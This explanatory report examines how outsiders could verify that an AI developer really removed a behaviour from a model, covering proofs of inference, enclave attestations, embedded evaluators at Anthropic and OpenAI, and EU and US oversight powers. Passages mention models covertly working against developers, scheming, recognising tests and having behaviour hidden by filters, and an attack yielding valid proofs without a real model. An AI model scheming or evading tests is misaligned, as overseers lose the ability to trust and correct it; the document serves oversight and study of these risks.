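NanoZK also proves a slightly simplified version of the model, which uses whole-number arithmetic and lookup tables. Wang found that the tables changed the models' perplexity by less than 0.0001. Song objects that such a version can still pick a different token from the real model when two tokens are nearly tied, and an honest company then can't prove the answer it gave. The two points are compatible because perplexity is an average over many tokens, so it can barely change even if the simplified version picks a different token in the answer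 being proved.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, made proofs much faster by checking far less. The company commits to all the model's activations. The verifier then picks one value in the output layer and checks it against the values that feed into it:

$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big)$$

Here a_j is the activation, the w_ij are the weights on its inputs, and φ is a fixed function. For example, with inputs of 1, 3 and 4 and weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, the sum is 1, so the recorded activation must equal φ(1). The verifier then picks one of the inputs at random, checks it the same way, and continues back to the original request.

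This takes milliseconds rather than minutes, and Anchuri and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. But the method reveals some of the model's internal values, and its guarantee covers only substitutes that behave very differently from the real model. Wren's two versions probably answer most requests nearly the same way, so the method is better suited to catching a provider that has switched to a cheaper model than one that has reversed an edit.

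| System | What the verifier checks | Largest test | Time to prove | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve-Next | 153 random samples | A full answer from a model with 0.6 billion weights | 450 seconds | Yes |
| NanoZK | Every layer | One layer with 128 numbers per token | 94 seconds | Yes |
| Anchuri and colleagues | Random paths through the model | Llama 2 with 7 billion weights | Milliseconds | No |

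Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, showed that a valid proof need not mean that the provider ran a substantial model.

### Trusted hardware

Instead of proving the calculation, a company can run the model in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, and have the hardware report what it has loaded. An enclave is an isolated part of a computer. If it works as intended, even the computer's owner can't see inside it or interfere with it. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory. It also hashes the firmware and the software in the enclave, and signs the hashes with a secret key that never leaves the chip, which produces a signed statement called an attestation. Outsiders can check the signature with the chip maker's public key and compare the hashes with those of software they have inspected.

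Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to connect an audit to the answers that users receive later. For Wren, their protocol would work like this:

1. An enclave starts with publicly known software and creates an encryption key. Its attestation shows Larkfield and the auditor that only this enclave can read what they send it.
2. Larkfield uploads the March checkpoint in encrypted form, and the auditor uploads the test prompts and the scoring program in the same way. Neither can see the other's files.
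3. The enclave runs the test. It publishes the result in a public log, with an attestation that includes the hashes of the checkpoint and the test.
4. To serve users, Larkfield starts another enclave, which downloads this record and then hashes the weights that Larkfield loads. If the hash doesn't match the audited checkpoint, the enclave stops.
5. A user sends an encrypted prompt and receives an answer, with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the checkpoint and the audit result.

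Larkfield can't tune the model to the auditor's prompts, because it never sees them. The comparison in the fourth step is exact, so the enclave would reject a checkpoint with one restored layer, while FlashProve-Next might accept it. The attestation covers hidden instructions and filters only if they also run inside the enclave and the hashes include them.

Users can also keep attested answers as evidence. For example, an attestation would have shown which checkpoint produced the video that Offlimits made with Grok.

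The protocol allows a company to audit a quantised copy of a model and serve the full version. An enclave can attest that the copy was made from the full model, but the audit still tests only an approximation of what users get. To check an edit, it would be better to audit the exact weights that Larkfield serves.

### Speed and size

Schnabl and colleagues tested the protocol on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, using a quantised Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. They sent 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

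| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four cores without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU without an enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10 per cent. It cost 2.2 times as much as the same cores without an enclave, mainly because it required a larger machine. The total cost was about 48 times that of a GPU, because this type of enclave couldn't use one. (The paper's summary gives a factor of 21.7, but that compares the GPU with processor cores outside an enclave.)

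GPUs that support enclaves remove most of this overhead. Song cites measurements by Cai and colleagues showing that the protection reduced the output of Nvidia's H100 by 2.9 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4 per cent with one. By comparison, proving an answer with FlashProve-Next takes about a hundred times as long as generating it. For a large model that answers millions of requests, trusted hardware is the only one of these options that can check the weights completely with a practical amount of computation.

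In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues noted that enclaves could not yet span several GPUs, so a model had to fit on one GPU, which the largest models don't. Song adds that this protection isn't available on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, which compete with Nvidia's GPUs. A developer that uses several kinds of chip might therefore be able to offer attestations for only some of its answers.

### Whom outsiders have to trust

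An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip maker's keys, firmware and design. Anyone who obtained the signing keys could sign false statements about any model. In the AWS prototype, Amazon supplied both the secure hardware and the data centre, so outsiders had to trust one company for both. Song prefers cryptographic proofs mainly because they don't depend on any particular chip.

Researchers have also found weaknesses in enclaves, including side channels, which leak secrets through traces such as timing, and attacks on how the hardware handles memory. Because the attestation covers the firmware, users can refuse versions with known faults, but this doesn't protect them from unreported faults.

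The risk is greater than usual when the company under suspicion owns the machines. Enclaves usually protect a customer's data from the company that runs the computer, but here they would have to protect the public from Larkfield, which would have physical access to its own servers and possibly a reason to tamper with them. Running Wren in an independent company's data centre would reduce this risk, but outsiders would still depend on the chip maker.

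Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the steps on hardware from several makers, so that each outsider can rely on the attestation they trust most. This would make the result more convincing, but every extra enclave would hold another copy of the test prompts and the weights, Larkfield's most valuable file, and a fault in any one enclave could leak both.

### What large developers offer

Most large developers don't even publish their hidden instructions. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared nine companies and found that only Anthropic and xAI did so for the models they had released. Anthropic's published instructions cover Claude's website and apps but not the version that other companies build into their software. They also leave out descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

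The evidence about proofs and attestations is less direct. Song wrote in November 2026 that customers of services with secret weights cannot verify which model, number format or hidden prompt the provider used. This suggests that no large developer was offering the public either one for its flagship models, though some may have had private arrangements with particular customers.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs some of the company's AI features, is probably the closest large-scale example. Schnabl and colleagues compare their system to it because outsiders can inspect the software in both. But Apple designed it mainly to protect users' data, not to show that a model still contains a particular edit.

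Smaller companies have begun to sell proofs of inference. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the start-up Attestable announced a system in August 2026, along with $20 million in funding. Its first version could handle up to 16,000 tokens and used whole-number arithmetic for the matrix multiplications. The company described its speed measurements, made on a single H100, as alpha results.

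## Giving auditors access inside the company

Larkfield's staff could settle many of the questions that outsiders need cryptography or statistics to answer. Its engineers know which training run produced the March checkpoint, and its server operators know which servers load it. An auditor with access inside the company can question these employees, read the company's records, and publish a conclusion without disclosing the records.

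### What the auditor needs to see

Each of the five statements in Larkfield's announcement calls for different material.

| Statement | What the auditor needs | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Something changed | The checkpoints from immediately before and after the edit | Identical weights, so a filter or an instruction explains the refusals |
| The change was of the kind described | The editing code, settings, training examples and logs | A different procedure from the one announced |
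| The behaviour is gone and not merely hidden | White-box access to both checkpoints, and all internal test results | Failures that Larkfield did not publish |
| The edited model answers users | The deployment configuration: which weights, instructions and filters each product loads | A product that still runs the February version |
| It still does | Continued access after release, with records of every update | A reversal, or later training that weakened the edit |

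The auditor can use the two checkpoints to compare weights and look for hidden knowledge, but should also test Wren with its filters off. If the fake alerts come back, the filters were only suppressing them. There is a precedent for this access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving versions of the company's models with and without safety measures to outside testers of biological and cybersecurity risks. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that evaluators also need white-box access because models may recognise tests.

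Internal test results should include the attempts that Larkfield abandoned. Suppose its engineers made 20 candidate edits, each of which still lets through 5 per cent of requests for fake alerts, and tested each one on 100 prompts. A single candidate has about a 4 per cent chance of failing at most once. If the results are independent, there is a 53 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 will fail at most once. Larkfield could then release that candidate and truthfully report a failure rate of 1 per cent or less on its own test. An auditor who knew about the other 19 would ask for a retest on new prompts.

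Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes a "process review", in which the developer documents each change it made during training and what prompted it. This record would show whether the developer kept adjusting the model until warning signs disappeared. Each adjustment may be reasonable, but together they may have trained the model only to avoid those signs. Apollo expects developers to share such records more readily than training data. It also admits that nobody yet knows how much adjustment is too much.

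To check the deployment configuration, the auditor should pick some servers and hash the weights loaded on them, rather than rely on a list Larkfield prepares. Attestations from trusted hardware could provide the same evidence without giving the auditor the weights.

Occasional visits are a poor way to check that the edited model stays in use. If Larkfield restored the February version for 30 days of the year, an auditor who inspected the servers on four random days would have a 29 per cent chance of catching it. With a complete log of what the servers loaded, the auditor could find the reversal at any later date, as long as Larkfield could not alter the log.

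### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has had employee-like access to Anthropic since October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. They work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools, but the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic describes these redactions as narrow. Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited publishing rights.

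On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each covering a particular subject, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table uses the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and the fuller account in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Subject at OpenAI | Material that could also help to check an edit |
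|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes made during training |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints and outputs from that run, monitoring records |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Selected tests, transcripts, a handful of models |
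| Goodfire, which studies the internals of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Analysis of activations and other internals |

None of these agreements, as published, covers checking a specific edit that OpenAI has announced. Apollo's comes closest, because an edit is a change made during training and Apollo can see the records of such changes. But its team will use them to judge whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, not whether a particular fix worked. OpenAI also limits this first phase to models during training and internal use, so an evaluator who established that an edit had worked would still have no agreed way to check which version the public gets, or whether OpenAI later restored the old one.

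Outsiders have already tested a deliberate change to a model. Before the current pilot, Apollo worked with OpenAI to stress-test training meant to prevent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). That was joint research on a technique, but the same approach would suit an announced edit.

METR's role at Anthropic could extend to checking model edits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September that embedded evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). A public promise to remove a behaviour could count as a commitment. But so far, METR's published reviews of Anthropic have covered catastrophic risks and the speed of AI research, and none has checked an announced edit.

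### Rights to publish

An auditor's finding helps the public only if the auditor may publish it. OpenAI's contract excerpts from November 2025 required outside testers to get its written approval before publishing research based on their work, which the company justified on grounds of confidentiality and factual accuracy. The 2026 agreements are less restrictive. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

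A separate rule covers conversations with staff. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. OpenAI calls this confirmation an "attestation", which is unrelated to the signed statements that secure processors produce. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Suppose a Larkfield engineer told an auditor that business customers never received the March version. To publish this under such a rule, the auditor would have to find the evidence in the server records or persuade Larkfield to confirm it.

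Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. For a claimed edit, this could keep the most useful evidence from the public, because a company may never release the checkpoints from just before and after the edit. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside the project, will receive Transluce's complete findings, including anything the public version leaves out.

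Under its principles for assessors, OpenAI can also ask for time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). If an auditor has found a reliable way to make Wren write fake alerts again, a short delay protects potential victims. The eventual report should still give the failure rates from before and after the fix. Otherwise, readers would learn that Wren passed in June but not that Larkfield's March announcement was false.

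### Testing claims that can turn out false

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. The proposal addresses the risk of scheming, and Apollo based many of the principles on auditing in other industries. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests find no tendency towards it, no model has attempted it during internal use, and monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

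To use this approach for Wren, Larkfield would first have to replace "we removed this ability" with statements that an auditor can test. For example:

1. The March checkpoint differs from the February one only because of the edit.
2. Larkfield made the edit by fine-tuning on a specified set of 5,000 refusals, with specified code and settings.
3. With all filters off, the March checkpoint writes a fake alert in response to fewer than 1 in 100 requests of agreed kinds.
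4. Every product has used the March checkpoint since 20 March.
5. Larkfield will record any later change to the weights, instructions or filters, and tell the auditor about it within a day.

The auditor and Larkfield would agree in advance what would count against each statement. One server that loaded the February checkpoint on 25 March would disprove the fourth statement. One fake alert in 1,000 test requests would not disprove the third, but 30 would. The auditor could mark each statement "confirmed", "false" or "not established". If Larkfield refused to release the server records, the auditor would have to mark the fourth statement "not established", even if everything else looked good.

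Apollo's claim about detection suggests a sixth statement, that Larkfield would notice if Wren began writing fake alerts again. To test it, the auditor could insert 200 fake alerts into copies of the service's logs and count how many the monitoring software flags. If the software flagged only 120, Larkfield could be missing many real failures.

A company may be reluctant to show an outsider its training data. Apollo Research suggests starting with two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave differently, and sharing only the data used between them. An edit made as a separate step produces such a pair. Larkfield could instead run the auditor's scoring instructions over the 5,000 refusals itself and return the scores and the highest-scoring examples. This would expose less data, but the auditor would have to trust Larkfield to use the right file unless Larkfield had committed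 to it beforehand.

Apollo also distinguishes between training data and algorithmic ideas. Training data are valuable mainly in bulk, so a company can let auditors read them on its own computers and limit how much they can take away. An algorithmic idea may be short enough for an auditor to remember, so companies rely on confidentiality agreements to protect it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

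Anthropic already writes its risk assessments as numbered claims. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses four narrower claims to support the conclusion that severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely. These claims cover earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the training of the current models, and test results. A reviewer can accept the conclusion and still reject one of the supporting claims.

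METR (2026) did something like this in February, when it read the unredacted version of an earlier report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

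*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's review of part of the August report. It was published in October, five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access. It doesn't show what METR can find with that access, because METR had agreed to the work earlier and the reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

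Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the private version that Anthropic had left out of the public one also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

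METR's later work used much more internal information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss.

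The same access led METR to be more critical of one of Anthropic's judgements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR knew much more in November than in October, but readers could check less of its reasoning. The redactions matter more because METR noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them. A report on Wren would have the same problem if it said only that "internal evidence supports Larkfield's claim". It would be more useful if the auditor could publish the number of tests, the failure rate and the products checked. Those details would reveal very little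 about how Larkfield trains its models.

### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to ensure that the new access produces useful results. Access alone may not be enough to verify an edit. An auditor may have a desk at Larkfield, an account on its systems and permission to read every training log, but if nobody has agreed what failure rate would falsify the claim, the auditor could write a long, honest report without settling whether Wren's ability is gone.

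Critics of OpenAI's agreements have focused on the access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the access falls short of that promise. Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December. They must ask OpenAI for anything beyond the agreed material, but they can publish which requests OpenAI refuses.

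Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). An employee who knows the company will be told may decide to say nothing. Yet an unplanned conversation may be the quickest way for an auditor to learn that one product never received an edit, and messages between engineers may show what they thought they had fixed.

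Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said assessors' access covers the tools and models that matter most for assessing the company's safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to people not on the approved list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Critics of Anthropic's arrangement mainly question METR's independence. SE Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published the details, that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a building with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. These ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and METR has contradicted Anthropic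 in print more than once. But a second auditor without those ties would make a favourable finding about an edit more convincing.

In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than a hundred researchers and others say that evaluators should have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees who do comparable work, speak to staff one to one, and accept no payment that depends on the result. They also say that the company should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and that any redaction should be limited in time and protect specific interests such as privacy, security or intellectual property. A time limit would suit model edits well, because training details that are sensitive at first may be much less so two years later, when researchers could still use them to check the auditor's conclusion.

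The companies' reasons for limits also apply to edits. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious people, and that other information, such as details about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. A detailed account of what still makes Wren write fake alerts would help fraudsters. If Larkfield had edited out someone's personal data, anyone with both checkpoints might recover it. These are good reasons to withhold some evidence from the public, but weaker reasons to withhold it from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

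### Who can demand access

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal authority to be there, while METR's access depends on Anthropic's agreement. If Larkfield refused to let anyone in, an outsider would need a law or a court order. The Amsterdam court ordered the companies behind Grok to explain in writing how they had complied with its ban, but did not send an auditor to inspect their systems.

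The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over general-purpose models, those that can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 91 lets it demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complied with the Act. For models that pose a "systemic risk", a category meant mainly for the most capable ones, that documentation must describe any fine-tuning or other adaptations. The Commission could therefore ask how a provider made an edit.

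Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It may do this to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the documents are not enough. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

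These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable, but providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Those duties are separate from the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

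The Commission cannot use Article 92 simply because a newspaper doubts a company's announcement. It would have to connect Wren's fake alerts to a duty under the Act or to a systemic risk, which would be easier for an edit meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons. The article also has no provision for giving the public the results. It doesn't create a permanent post inside the company either, so the Commission might need a new request to check whether the edit was still in place a year later.

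The United States relies on voluntary promises for now. Companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. But hiring an auditor doesn't oblige a company to have any particular edit checked.

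Congress is considering three major AI proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

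The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to what an auditor of Larkfield would need, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could be present when a company edited a model and when it updated that model months later. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it immediately, the evaluators would probably not arrive before the middle of 2028.
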